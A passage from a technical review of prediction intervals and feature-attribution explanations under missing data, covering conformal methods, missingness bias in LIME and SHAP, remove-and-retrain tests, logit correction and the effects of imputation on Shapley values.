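Interval widths that depend on which inputs are missing can also indicate which inputs matter. Kong and colleagues predicted foreign investment from three features in a small set of economic records from Chinese provinces. The localised method's intervals had an average width of 3.03 with all three features, 3.16 without court income, and 5.49 without the amount of foreign capital already in use. The width of ordinary conformal intervals stayed near 3.6, and they covered only 76% of the provinces missing the foreign capital figure.

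### Guarantees when the gaps are not random

Values in hospital data are rarely missing completely at random (MCAR). *Imputation for prediction* (2024) notes that researchers generally assume naturally occurring missing values are missing not at random (MNAR), and that most imputation methods are invalid in that case.

No method can give informative intervals for every mask without further assumptions. Zaffran and colleagues proved in 2024 that a method with 90% coverage for each mask under every distribution must return the entire range of outcomes almost 90% of the time for a very rare mask, because the data contain too little evidence about patients with that mask to exclude any outcome. The same holds if the method has to work only under MCAR, or only when the mask adds no information about the outcome. Informative intervals for rare masks require restrictions on both how values go missing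 and how the mask relates to the outcome.

The restriction on the outcome may matter more. In the 2024 simulations, CP-MDA-Nested* kept its coverage for each mask in five MAR and 11 MNAR settings, which its proof does not cover. It lost coverage when the outcome depended on the mask in a way the features could not explain, unless the imputation was accurate enough. Kong and colleagues found something similar in a simulation using networks on eight features, whose chance of being missing depended on their own values but where the mask had no further connection with the outcome. As the number of missing features rose from zero to seven, the localised method's coverage stayed between 89% and 91%, while that of conformalised quantile regression fell from 96% to 59%.

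This condition can easily fail on a hospital ward, because a doctor may skip the lactate test when a patient looks healthy, and the record may not describe how the patient looked. Deleting a measured lactate from another patient's record simulates a lost result rather than a doctor's decision that the test was unnecessary.

Fan and colleagues correct the calibration cases for this difference. Their method fills the gaps in each calibration case with random draws from plausible values, using the known outcome to improve the draws. It then deletes the features that the new patient lacks. Finally, it weights each case by a density ratio, as in weighted conformal prediction. The ratio compares how likely the case's outcome and remaining values are among real patients with the new patient's mask and among the altered calibration cases. A variant that needs less computation, ARC, keeps each case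 with probability proportional to the same ratio and then applies ordinary split conformal prediction.

With the true ratio, the method has mask-conditional validity for MCAR, MAR and MNAR missing data, provided that the imputation can produce every kind of case that occurs. This is compatible with the impossibility result because the true ratio already includes information about how patients with that mask differ. In practice, a classifier estimates the ratio by learning to distinguish a case's own mask from randomly assigned ones. Coverage can then fall short by as much as the total variation distance between the distributions of the reweighted cases and the real patients with that mask.

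Fan and colleagues tested the method with quantile forests. On the ten simulated features with half of all values missing, intervals were on average 30% narrower than with the nested form. Without the weights, coverage for the worst mask was still about 89%, so most of the improvement there came from matching the masks. With 100 features, the weighted version covered about 88% of cases, below its 90% target, while ARC covered 91%. ARC reached the target largely by giving wide intervals for all masks. Its average widths ranged only from 27.9 to 28.4, while the ideal widths ranged from about 18 for the easiest masks to 27 for the hardest.

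Fan, Vo and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Imputation*, avoid imputation by using boosted trees, which can accept missing values directly. They represent each case by its mask and the output of every tree, and fit a threshold for the conformal scores as a weighted sum of these numbers. The fitting procedure penalises large weights on the trees but not on the mask. As a result, for a 90% target, no more than about 10% of the cases with missing lactate can have scores above the threshold, and the same holds for every other feature.

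This guarantee holds for any missingness mechanism, but it is weaker than mask-conditional validity. Suppose that lactate and blood pressure are each missing for 20% of patients, independently, and that coverage is 95% when exactly one is missing and 70% when both are. Among patients without lactate, 80% still have a blood pressure, so their coverage is 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.70 = 0.90. Coverage is also 0.90 among patients without a blood pressure. A 90% guarantee therefore holds for each missing feature, even though patients who lack both values have only 70% coverage.

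Fan and colleagues also guarantee coverage for each full mask that occurs in the calibration set by adding a free weight for it. For other masks, the guarantee is approximate, and its error depends on the size of the calibration set, the strength of the penalty, and how well the trees and the mask together can single out patients with that mask. With a fixed penalty, halving the error term that depends on calibration set size requires 16 times as many calibration cases.

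| Method | What it guarantees | Main conditions | Models tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact augmentation | Coverage for each full mask | MCAR; mask says nothing more about the outcome | Neural networks |
| Nested augmentation, modified version | Coverage for each full mask | The same, and more gaps mean more spread | Neural networks |
| Non-exchangeable and localised | Coverage for each full mask | MCAR; a milder condition on the outcome | Neural networks |
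| Impute, mask and reweight | Coverage for each full mask, any mechanism | True density ratio | Quantile forests |
| Tree embedding | Coverage for each missing feature and each mask seen in calibration; approximate for other masks | Independent cases from one distribution; further conditions for other masks | Boosted trees |

The tree method's hardest realistic test was to predict how long intensive-care patients would stay, using 300 features that summarise irregular measurements in their records. The 2,331 test patients had 50 different masks. On average, coverage for a mask fell short of the 90% target by less than half a percentage point. Replacing the tree outputs with imputed values plus the mask still gave 89% coverage over all patients, but the average shortfall rose to 4.9 points, with 27 of the 50 masks below the target. The tree method's failures were concentrated in a few masks,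 and those with coverage below 85% had appeared in the calibration set fewer than two times on average.

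## Do explanation methods mislead by removing features?

Explanation methods that remove features can mislead, because the model's output may depend on what replaces those features. LIME, SHAP and similar methods explain a prediction by running the model on many altered copies of the input, most of which are unlike anything in the training data. So even if a patient's record is complete and the scan is ordinary, the explanation can be based on out-of-distribution inputs. Many tests of explanations remove features in the same way, so a misleading explanation can pass them.

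### What the model receives

Occlusion, the simplest of these methods, covers one patch of the image at a time with black or grey and scores that patch by how far the predicted probability falls from its value on the full image. An image of 224 by 224 pixels contains 196 patches of 16 by 16 pixels, so scoring every patch takes 197 runs of the model, including one on the full image.

LIME alters the image much more. It makes many copies, for instance 1,000, and paints over randomly chosen patches in each with a placeholder colour. It then fits its linear model to the network's logit for the class originally predicted. If each patch has an even chance of being painted over, a typical copy has about 98 black squares and hardly any copy has fewer than 70, so the network never receives the original image with only one part missing.

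SHAP replaces every feature outside the group it is testing. In text, the replacement is usually a special token or a dummy word, and in a patient's record it is an average or a value from another patient. The Shapley formula gives every group size the same total weight, so the model must also produce outputs for inputs in which almost every feature has been replaced.

Convolutional networks slide filters across an image and need a value at every pixel, so removing a patch means replacing its pixels with other values. In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) blacked out parts of a photograph of a flatworm. A ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network, then classified the picture as a crossword puzzle, a jigsaw puzzle or a cliff dwelling, depending on which patches were black. LIME would attribute the fall in the "flatworm" score to the loss of the original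 patches, even though the black squares themselves look like a crossword grid.

### Measuring missingness bias

Missingness bias is a systematic distortion of predictions caused by such placeholders. Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, measure it with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares two distributions. Let $p_k$ be the share of clean inputs that the model assigns to class $k$, and $q_k$ the share after each feature has been removed at random with a fixed probability. Then

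$$\text{bias}(f)=D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q\,\|\,p)=\sum_k q_k\ln\frac{q_k}{p_k}$$

Suppose a model labels half of the clean scans "tumour" and half "healthy", but labels 80% of the masked scans "healthy". The bias is 0.8 ln(0.8/0.5) + 0.2 ln(0.2/0.5) = 0.376 − 0.183 = 0.19 nats, the unit for natural logarithms. The bias would be zero if the shares had stayed at 50/50.

The formula uses only overall class shares. If masking switched equal numbers of predictions from "tumour" to "healthy" and from "healthy" to "tumour", the bias would be zero even if half of all predictions had changed. A model can also have a positive bias when it behaves sensibly. If 60% of clean scans are classified as healthy and a mask hides everything, the best guess is always "healthy", which gives a bias of ln(1/0.6) = 0.51 nats. The measure is therefore most informative when the masks leave enough evidence to support the original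 prediction.

### Black patches in convolutional networks and transformers

Jain and colleagues compared the ResNet-50 with ViT-S, a vision transformer of similar size, on 10,000 photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled images. A vision transformer first turns each patch into a token, a list of numbers that also encodes the patch's position. Its later layers accept any number of tokens, so the researchers removed a patch by dropping its token. For the ResNet, they painted the patch black.

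As the researchers blacked out more patches, the ResNet's predictions concentrated on a few unrelated classes, such as maze, crossword puzzle and carton, while the transformer's stayed spread across the classes. The ResNet's predictions also changed quickly when the researchers started with the least salient patches, which mostly lie in the background. Once a quarter of the image was gone, its new predictions had little relation in meaning to the old ones. When the transformer's prediction changed, the new class was usually related to the old one.

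Replacing patches with the dataset's average colour, a random colour for each image or a random colour for each pixel gave similar results to black. Blurring the patches reduced the bias, but a blurred patch still reveals some of its content, and Jain and colleagues could often guess the class from a fully blurred photograph. Black patches also affected the transformer less than the ResNet, although dropping tokens worked better still. Part of the transformer's advantage therefore comes from its design or training rather than from dropping tokens.

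The researchers then generated LIME explanations with eight placeholder colours and compared the highest-scoring patches for all 28 pairs of colours. For the ResNet, the lists from two colours agreed hardly more than random lists would, so switching from black to blue could change the explanation of the same prediction. The transformer's explanations agreed perfectly because dropping a token involves no colour, so their agreement is not evidence that they were right.

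Jain and colleagues ran a more informative test, in which they removed the highest-scoring patches and counted how many predictions changed. For both a ResNet and a transformer, they ranked patches by LIME scores from the model itself, from a copy trained with another random seed, and from the other architecture, as well as by random scores. For the ResNet, removing patches changed predictions at about the same rate whichever scores they used. For the transformer, predictions changed fastest with its own scores and next fastest with the copy's, while the ResNet's scores and the random ones had little effect. The ResNet's LIME scores may still have been better than random, because the test replaced removed patches with black ones, which may have changed the predictions regardless of what they covered. After the researchers retrained the ResNet on images with half of the patches removed, its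 predictions also changed fastest with its own scores.

### Which value should replace a feature?

Besides introducing bias, a fixed placeholder can hide the importance of features that match it. Replacing a black patch with black changes nothing, so the patch scores zero even if the model responds to its darkness. Integrated gradients have the same weakness because they multiply by the input's difference from the baseline. This matters for medical scans, which often contain large dark areas.

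Some methods draw a removed feature's replacement values from data instead of using a single arbitrary colour or number. The draws can be independent of the remaining features, as in marginal Shapley values, or conditional on them. For a linear model, replacing the feature with its average gives the same scores as independent draws. The scores can differ for a curved function such as $x^2$, because averaging the function's outputs over the draws generally gives a different value from applying the function to the average input.

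The choice between independent and conditional draws matters most when features share information. Suppose a hospital stores the same lactate result in two columns, A and B, and a model computes 3 × A and does not use B. The average lactate is 2. For a patient with a lactate of 4, the model outputs 12, which is 6 above its average output.

With a fixed average or independent draws, column A gets all 6 points because changing B never changes the output. With conditional draws, knowing either column reveals the other, so the output is 6 when neither is known and 12 when one or both are. The first column added contributes 6 and the second contributes nothing. Averaging over the two orders gives each column 3 points, even though the model never uses B.

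Suppose a second model computes 3 × A + 30 × (A − B). The columns are always equal, so the extra term is zero and this model gives every real patient the same score as the first.

| How the value is replaced | 3 × A: credit to A, B | 3 × A + 30 × (A − B): credit to A, B |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed average | 6, 0 | 66, −60 |
| Independent draws | 6, 0 | 66, −60 |
| Conditional draws | 3, 3 | 3, 3 |

Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020), in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*, object to independent draws because such draws splice data points together, so the model runs on highly unrealistic inputs. They consider this splicing justified only if all the features are independent. In the example, the scores of 66 and −60 come entirely from spliced records in which A and B differ, which never happens in a real record. Training does not constrain a network's output on such records, so two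 networks that agree on every patient can receive very different explanations. Someone can also exploit this. Sridhar and colleagues cite work on models that hide their use of race or gender from explanation methods by taking advantage of how those methods react to altered inputs.

The argument for independent draws is that an explanation should show what the output would be if someone changed the number in one column and left the rest alone. *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (2019) treats feature relevance as a causal problem of this kind. Unrealistic records are then acceptable, because the question is about the function the network computes, not the patients it is used on. If a loan model doesn't use an applicant's gender, an auditor needs gender to score zero, but conditional draws could give it a nonzero score because it correlates with income. By the same reasoning,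 the scores of 66 and −60 are a useful warning, since the second model would fail badly if a clerk updated one column and forgot the other.

*Causal Shapley Values* (2020) proposes another approach, which requires knowing how the features affect one another. It assigns each feature its total effect on the prediction, split into direct and indirect effects. If age raises blood pressure and a model uses only blood pressure, age has an indirect effect but no direct one. A method that replaces removed features with independently drawn values would assign age no effect.

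Conditional draws are also much harder to produce. Frye and colleagues propose training either a generative model that supplies plausible values for the missing features or a separate model that predicts the output directly from the features that remain. Either model can be wrong, particularly for rare combinations, and its errors carry over into the explanation. Conditional draws suit a user who wants to know which information in the record supports the prediction, while a developer who wants to know which columns the network uses is better served by independent draws. Neither can tell what a list of scores means without knowing how the missing features were replaced.

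### Tests that remove features again

Most tests of faithfulness also rely on removal. A deletion test removes features in order of their scores and tracks the prediction. If the explanation is good, the prediction should change quickly. Two related measures use the top $k$ features and the probability of the predicted class $\hat y$:

$$\text{sufficiency}=f(x)_{\hat y}-f(x_{\text{top}})_{\hat y},\qquad \text{comprehensiveness}=f(x)_{\hat y}-f(x_{\text{rest}})_{\hat y}$$

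Here $x_{\text{top}}$ keeps only the top $k$ features, and $x_{\text{rest}}$ keeps everything else. A good explanation has low sufficiency, meaning that the chosen features almost support the prediction by themselves, and high comprehensiveness, meaning that the prediction weakens greatly without them.

Suppose a model gives a scan a tumour probability of 0.90. Keeping only the four top patches lowers the probability to 0.85, a sufficiency of 0.05. Blacking out those four lowers it to 0.30, a comprehensiveness of 0.60. Although both scores look excellent, blacking out four random patches might lower the probability to 0.40, a comprehensiveness of 0.50. Only 0.10 of the original 0.60 would then reflect the choice of patches. The sufficiency test changes the image even more, because it removes 192 of the 196 patches.

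An explanation can also pass the test because it reflects the effect of the placeholder. If black squares near the centre of an image make a network predict "crossword", LIME gives the central patches high scores. A deletion test that uses black squares removes those patches first, so the prediction changes and the explanation passes.

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, measured how much altering inputs can reduce a model's accuracy. They replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with the average colour. A ResNet-50 trained on intact photographs classified 76.68% of intact images correctly, but only 0.5% of the altered ones. A new network trained and tested on altered images reached 63.53%. Most of the information needed for the task was therefore still present, and the first network failed largely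 because the altered images were unfamiliar.

### Remove and retrain

Hooker and colleagues therefore proposed a test called remove-and-retrain (ROAR):

1. Compute an attribution for every training and test image.
2. Replace the highest-scoring pixels, for example the top 10%, with the average colour.
3. Train a new network from scratch on the altered training images and measure its accuracy on the altered test images.
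4. Repeat with larger shares of pixels, up to 90%. The faster the accuracy falls, the better the attribution method scores.

The researchers applied it to 18 versions of attribution methods on three image collections and trained five networks for each setting. Plain gradients, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation, a variant of the gradient method, did no better than random scores or an edge detector, which does not use the network. SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad did much better. Both compute gradients on several noisy copies of the image. SmoothGrad-Squared then averages the squared gradients, while VarGrad takes the variance of the gradients.

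The main objection is that ROAR tests a different network from the one the attribution describes. Hooker and colleagues concede this, and *GANMEX* (2020) concludes that ROAR reveals more about which features are important in the dataset than about a particular model. In the example of the two lactate columns, a correct attribution for the first model identifies column A as important. After someone removes A, a new model learns to use column B and is just as accurate, so the correct attribution gets no credit under ROAR. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that accuracy may not fall until every copy of the information is removed, so they test several levels of removal.

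Hooker and colleagues' own artificial example can also support the objection. It has 16 features, of which only four carry information about the outcome, and all 16 share a large common noise. They ranked the 12 uninformative features first, as the worst possible explanation. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly as they removed these features, which made the ranking look good. With retraining, accuracy did not fall until they had removed all 12 uninformative features, 75% of the total, and started on the informative ones. They count this as a success for ROAR. But the least-squares model they used can use the uninformative features to subtract the shared noise, and its output then depends on them. A faithful attribution for that model would have to assign them some importance, even though a retrained model doesn't need them.

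The shapes of the removed areas can also distort ROAR's results. If an attribution traces the outline of a bird and the test removes the bird, the blank area is still bird-shaped, so the new network can learn to recognise the shape and stay accurate. *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022) found that this leak strongly affects the results of such tests. Rong and colleagues measured how much the shapes reveal by training a network to predict the class from the masks alone, without pixel values.

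A preference for large connected areas can also distort the scores. Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, applied ROAR to photographs of birds with two kinds of random mask, neither containing information about the network. The retrained network's accuracy was 0.71 when scattered pixels covering half of the image were removed, and 0.28 when one solid rectangle of the same area was removed. Neighbouring pixels resemble one another, so a network can fill in scattered gaps but not a large hole.

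Song and colleagues then blurred real attribution maps before the test. Blurring uses only the map, so it cannot add information about the model, yet it improved the average ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons. A second kind of smoothing did so in 74. Some of the improvements were small, and the comparisons are not independent because they share datasets and methods. In an earlier experiment on small photographs, *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) similarly found that smoothing one method's maps raised its ROAR performance to the level of two methods with naturally smooth maps. Hooker and colleagues had noticed that their two best methods seemed to remove whole objects, so part of those methods' success may come from the shape of their maps.

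### Tests without full retraining

Rong and colleagues' own test, remove and debias (ROAD), replaces the removed pixels with noisy values interpolated from their surroundings, which makes the shape of the mask harder to detect. It also skips retraining, which reduces computation by up to 99%. ROAD still tends to give smooth maps better scores. In Song and colleagues' experiments, blurring the maps improved their ROAD scores in 78 of 81 comparisons.

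In *F-Fidelity*, Zheng, Shirani and colleagues (2024) fine-tune one copy of the network on inputs with randomly chosen features removed, and use that copy to test every explanation. Because the removal is random, the copy cannot learn to recognise the pattern of features that a particular explanation method removes. Each test removes a random subset of the features ranked most important, and never more than the largest share of the input removed in fine-tuning. For example, if fine-tuning removed up to 10% of a 1,000-pixel image and an explanation marks 500 pixels as important, the test removes at most 100 of them at a time.

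Zheng and colleagues checked the test itself by replacing growing shares of explanations from an established method with noise. More noise should make an explanation worse, so the correct ranking is known in advance. They measured how well each test recovered this ranking for a ResNet. The table covers tests that remove the important pixels. A value of 1 means the correct order and −1 the reverse (the paper uses the opposite signs). Grad-CAM explanations mark broad regions of an image, and R-Fidelity is an earlier test that uses random partial removal but no fine-tuning.

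| Images and explanation method | Ordinary removal | ROAR | R-Fidelity | F-Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, SmoothGrad-Squared | 0.68 | 0.66 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| CIFAR-100, Grad-CAM | −0.81 | −0.99 | −0.20 | 0.60 |
| Tiny ImageNet, SmoothGrad-Squared | 0.69 | 0.83 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Tiny ImageNet, Grad-CAM | 0.97 | −0.63 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

For Grad-CAM on CIFAR-100, ordinary removal and ROAR ranked the noisiest explanations near the top. Only F-Fidelity had a positive value, and that value was far from perfect. In the other three rows, R-Fidelity did as well as F-Fidelity, so removing fewer features at a time seems to account for most of the improvement. When the researchers removed the unimportant pixels instead, all four tests recovered the correct order. For a recurrent network on film reviews, ordinary removal already worked, and F-Fidelity did not improve on it.

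The method of checking is also limited, because noise makes an explanation worse only if the explanation was faithful to begin with, and nobody knows whether Grad-CAM is faithful on these networks. The fine-tuned copy is still a different model, although it is probably closer to the original than one trained from scratch.

Progress on one set of networks may not carry over to another. In *On the Evaluation Consistency of Attribution-based Explanations*, Duan, Li and colleagues compared eight attribution methods on six network architectures and four datasets. They found that the rankings differed widely between architectures, datasets and test procedures, and were stable only between stages of the same training run. ROAD was no more consistent than simple baselines across this wider range of settings. A developer therefore has to test an attribution method on the network in question rather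 than choose one from a published ranking.

### Four kinds of repair

There are four places to intervene: the substitute values, the network's training, its architecture and its output.

| Repair | What changes | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Replacement | The content of the gap, such as an average, a blur or a generated patch | The substitute can reveal the old content or add misleading new content |
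| Training | The network's parameters, through training on inputs with gaps | It needs access to the network and produces a different model |
| Architecture | The way the network accepts gaps, such as dropped tokens | Only some designs allow it |
| Output correction | The logits, after the network has run | It can use only the information left in the logits |

Replacement is the easiest method to try, but Jain and colleagues' results with different colours show that a simple substitute may help little. Training on masked images worked for their ResNet. Dropping tokens made retraining unnecessary for the transformer in their experiments, and its behaviour hardly changed when they retrained it anyway. This is valuable for explanations because the user can query the original model.

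Built-in support for missing values does not always help. XGBoost, a boosted-tree method, accepts missing values directly, but Sridhar and colleagues found that using this option increased missingness bias on two of their three tabular datasets. Boosted trees learn which branch to follow for a missing value from the missing values in their training data. If the training data had few missing values, or if values were missing for medical reasons, the branch may be a poor choice for a value that an explanation method has deleted.

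### Correcting the output

MCal, the method of Sridhar and colleagues, leaves the network alone and corrects its logits $z$ with a matrix $W$ and a vector $b$:

$$R(z)=Wz+b$$

To fit them, the researchers run the network on a full input $x$ and record the predicted class $\hat y(x)$. They then run it on a masked copy $x'$ and choose $W$ and $b$ to make the original class as probable as possible:

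$$\min_{W,b}\;\mathbb{E}\Bigl[-\ln \operatorname{softmax}\bigl(R(f(x'))\bigr)_{\hat y(x)}\Bigr]$$

Fitting the correction requires only pairs of outputs, not diagnoses. For the four classes in the researchers' brain-scan dataset, $W$ contains 16 numbers and $b$ contains four. The problem is convex, so any minimum the fitting procedure finds is global. Fitting took at most five seconds in their timing runs. The number of parameters grows with the square of the number of classes, so the method can overfit when there are many classes and few examples. The bias also depends on how much of the input is missing, so the researchers recommend a separate correction for each level of removal, such as one for inputs missing a quarter of their patches and another for inputs missing half.

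They tested MCal on eight medical datasets:

- **Images:** a vision transformer on brain scans, chest X-rays and breast tissue slides, with black patches as placeholders.
- **Text:** the language model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on two sets of medical exam questions, with a dummy word in place of each removed word.
- **Tables:** XGBoost on intensive-care records, breast cancer measurements and fetal heart recordings, with averages in the gaps.

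Only the first two groups involve deep networks. The comparison methods included other substitutes, fine-tuning on masked inputs, changes of architecture and two standard calibration methods. Fine-tuning left the least bias on the brain scans, 0.0007 nats. On the three tabular datasets it left between 0.006 and 0.007 nats, while MCal left as little as 0.00002. Sridhar and colleagues report that MCal was often better overall than methods that need more computation. Temperature scaling, one of the standard calibration methods, could do little to reduce the measured bias because it does not change the top class, and the measure counts only the top class.

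The comparison with fine-tuning also favours MCal, because the researchers gave MCal a separate correction for every level of removal but fine-tuned one model on inputs with each feature missing half of the time. MCal usually did worse than fine-tuning when it used a single correction for all levels. Results on the tabular data were mixed when the researchers fine-tuned for longer.

A low bias is also easier to achieve than accurate predictions on masked inputs. In the earlier example with 80% "healthy" predictions, adding a constant to the "tumour" logit until the predictions split 50/50 again would remove the bias, even if the wrong scans were now labelled "tumour". MCal appears to do more, because Sridhar and colleagues report that accuracy on masked inputs improved at every level of removal. Accuracy on complete inputs did not fall.

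On the brain scans, LIME and SHAP explanations of the corrected model had better sufficiency than those of the original. LIME also gave less weight to the edges of the scans, where tumours are rare. For an exam question put to GPT-4o-mini, the correction raised the score of "hematuria" (blood in the urine), a typical sign of the drug side effect in the question. A medically sensible list of words shows only that the explanation is plausible, and the researchers note that such examples still need expert review and further tests of faithfulness.

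### What MCal's objective rewards

MCal learns to give the original answer when part of the input is missing. That is the right goal if the mask hides only background. In one of Sridhar and colleagues' brain scans, for example, masking changed the network's answer from "tumour" to "healthy" although the tumour was still visible. If the mask hides the tumour itself, the network should become less sure, but MCal still learns to answer "tumour".

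Suppose a network labels 75 of 100 clean scans "tumour", and every scan is then fully masked. The masked scans all produce the same logits, which the original network converts to a tumour probability of 0.10. The best correction MCal can learn raises this to 0.75, the share of scans that originally received that label. For a scan with an original probability of 0.95, the patch scores together must then account for a difference of 0.20 instead of 0.85. Neither figure is simply wrong. The 0.20 is measured against an average scan, as in Shapley values based on draws from the data, and the 0.85 against a black image. But a doctor who does not know this could conclude from the smaller scores that the tumour hardly mattered.

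The correction can also hide a loss of evidence by amplifying a signal that the original network barely uses. Suppose most tumour patients were examined on one scanner, and the scanner leaves a faint trace in the logits even when the mask covers the tumour. If the original network barely responds to this trace, masking the tumour might lower its tumour probability from 0.95 to 0.10. MCal can amplify the trace because the trace helps to predict the original answer, so the corrected probability might fall only to 0.90. The explanation would then give the tumour a low score, although the original network depended on it.

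The published measures cannot distinguish this effect from a real repair. Sridhar and colleagues report that removing the top features changed the corrected model's predictions less, which they count as greater robustness. But this quantity is also known as comprehensiveness, and a low value is normally taken as a sign of a poor explanation. A more direct check would use scans on which a radiologist has outlined the tumour, masking the tumour in some copies and an equal area of healthy tissue in others. With a good correction, the predicted tumour probability should still fall when the tumour is masked, but not when healthy tissue is masked.

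Even if a correction passed this check, the explanation would describe the corrected model rather than the original, which is similar to the objection to ROAR. A hospital could avoid part of this mismatch by also using the corrected model for its predictions. But if each level of removal had its own correction, complete scans would pass only through the correction for inputs with nothing missing. The explanation would depend mainly on the other corrections, which the hospital would never use to make a diagnosis.

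## How do explanations change when missing values have been filled in?

Imputation affects explanations in two ways. Filling in missing values in the training data changes the fitted model, so its explanations can differ even for patients with complete records. Filling in missing values in the input leaves the model unchanged, but the explanation then describes a record in which some values are guesses. In several published tests, explanations changed much more than prediction accuracy did, so good accuracy after imputation is weak evidence that the explanations are still right.

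### A changed input and a changed model

Suppose a linear model adds 2 points of risk for each unit of urea, a waste product that doctors measure to check the kidneys. The average urea is 5 and a patient's true value is 8, so urea's attribution should be 2 × (8 − 5) = 6 points. If the result is missing and the hospital fills in the average, the attribution is 0, as it was for the mean-imputed lactate in the earlier example. *Explainability of Machine Learning Models under Missing Data* (Vo, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) proves that this happens to every mean-imputed value in a linear model with one feature. These zeros also lower the feature's global importance, which is usually the average size of its attributions over all patients. If 40% of the test patients lack a urea result at random, urea looks about 40% less important.

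The zero is faithful to the model, which received a urea of 5, a value that has no effect compared with the average. But it is misleading if a doctor takes it as information about the patient's kidneys. Most studies therefore start from complete records, delete some values, impute them, and compare the resulting explanations with those for the original records.

The effect of the training route appears only when the model has at least two features. Suppose the outcome is 2 × urea plus noise, and creatinine, another kidney marker, has a correlation of 0.8 with urea but no effect of its own. Both are rescaled to mean 0 and variance 1. Half of the training patients lack a urea result, completely at random. If the researcher fills those gaps with the average urea, only creatinine carries information about the urea of those patients, so a linear regression gives it a large coefficient. If the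 researcher instead predicts each missing urea from creatinine, the regression recovers the original coefficients of 2 for urea and 0 for creatinine.

| How the gaps are filled | Coefficients: urea, creatinine | Attributions if both are measured at 1 | Attributions if creatinine is 1 and urea is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| No gaps | 2, 0 | 2, 0 | – |
| Average | 1.06, 1.18 | 1.06, 1.18 | 0, 1.18 |
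| Prediction from creatinine | 2, 0 | 2, 0 | 1.6, 0 |

The second row correctly describes a different model, one that uses creatinine even for patients whose urea is known. A researcher who takes its attributions as facts about disease would overrate creatinine. In the third row, the patient without a urea result gets 1.6 points for urea, although the imputed value came entirely from creatinine. To see which measurements support the prediction, one would have to explain the imputation and the model together as a single function of the recorded values. Creatinine would then receive the 1.6 points.

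Vo and colleagues also argue that gaps in the training data can raise a feature's importance, because mean imputation lowers the feature's variance, which is the denominator of the regression slope. In their one-feature model, however, mean imputation also lowers the covariance by the same proportion on average. The slope is exactly what the complete rows alone would give, so under MCAR it changes only by chance.

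One could also discard the incomplete cases. *AICO* (2025), which presents a significance test for features, notes that filling gaps with a constant can distort covariances and hence importance rankings, and that using only complete cases avoids this. But if the gaps are MAR or MNAR, the result describes a feature's importance among the kind of patients who had it measured, which may differ from its importance in the whole population.

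### How far attributions move in practice

Vo and colleagues deleted 20% to 80% of the values in four public datasets completely at random. They filled the gaps with six methods and also trained XGBoost on the incomplete data directly. The table shows the results for California house prices with 20% of values missing, averaged over ten repetitions. Both columns are mean squared errors, the first for predicted prices and the second for Shapley values compared with those from the original data.

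| Method | Prediction error | Shapley error |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the feature | 0.254 | 0.175 |
| Chained equations (MICE), which predict each incomplete feature from the others in turn | 0.239 | 0.077 |
| DIMV, which uses a regularised normal distribution | 0.239 | 0.054 |
| missForest, which uses random forests | 0.174 | 0.061 |
| SOFT-IMPUTE, which approximates the data table with a simpler one | 0.263 | 0.096 |
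| GAIN, a generative neural network | 0.317 | 0.217 |
| XGBoost without imputation | 0.223 | 0.354 |

missForest gave the best predictions and DIMV the most accurate Shapley values. Their Shapley errors are close, and the published table does not give the spread over the ten repetitions, so this pair is weak evidence of a conflict between the two goals. Mean imputation and MICE make a clearer case. Mean imputation raised the prediction error by only 6% compared with MICE, but its Shapley error was more than twice as large. The conflict is not universal either. On images of handwritten digits, missForest had both the most accurate imputed pixels and the smallest Shapley error at every missing rate.

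XGBoost's Shapley values were compared with those of a linear regression on the original data. A set of trees would have different Shapley values from a linear model even with nothing missing, so XGBoost's large error does not show that native handling of missing values ruins explanations. On the California data, the error was nearly constant, at 0.354 with 20% missing and 0.346 with 80%, which suggests that most of it came from the difference between the models. On a small diabetes dataset, it rose from 0.063 to 0.224, so missing values probably contributed to the error there.

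Some individual attributions also point to a real effect of the gaps. With 40% of the California values missing, a missing median income had Shapley values of up to about 1.6, which strongly raised the predicted price. The researchers had deleted the incomes at random, so a gap carried no information about the price. But the trees still have to send a missing value down one branch or the other, and the attribution reflects which branch it takes.

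The study's ranking of the imputation methods is less secure than its general finding that they lead to different explanations, for two reasons. First, one passage describes using linear regression after imputation, while another describes using XGBoost. Second, the prediction errors barely depend on how much data is missing. With mean imputation, the error on the California data was 0.254 with 20% of values missing and 0.243 with 80% missing, although one would expect it to be far worse with 80% missing.

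Explanations changed less in a comparison within one type of model. *ITU-DESC* (2026) presents a dementia risk score built with CatBoost, another boosted-tree method, on data from the UK Biobank, a large British health study. Its developers filled each missing value with a random draw that did not depend on the participant. To check the feature ranking, they refitted the model on the same 38 features and let CatBoost handle the missing values itself. The same six features stayed at the top, among them age and two genetic measures. Most changes were small and in the middle of the ranking, though length of mobile phone use fell from 25th to 34th place. The developers therefore rely mainly on features that ranked highly both times. Agreement between the two treatments does not prove that either is right, but a feature that moves nine places should be interpreted more cautiously than one that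 keeps its rank.

As the score's developers point out, random draws also remove any information carried by the fact that a value is missing. Other imputation methods can leave that information in the data. *Identifying the severity of diabetic retinopathy by visual function measures* used a well-established imputation procedure, but its ensemble models still picked up cases where one patient group lacked a measurement more often than the others. This is expected from Le Morvan and colleagues' proof, since a flexible model can usually recover which values were missing from the imputed data. A high importance for an eye test may therefore partly reflect who took the test rather than how well they saw.

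Accuracy does not reveal such problems. *The impact of imputation quality on machine learning classifiers* used simulated data designed so that all features were equally important. For each type of classifier, it compared the Shapley values of two models that both predicted well, one trained on well-imputed data and the other on poorly imputed data. According to a summary by Vo and colleagues, the poorly imputed data led to misleading feature importance, with lopsided distributions of Shapley values where the design implied symmetrical ones.

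### Imputing test data while the model stays fixed

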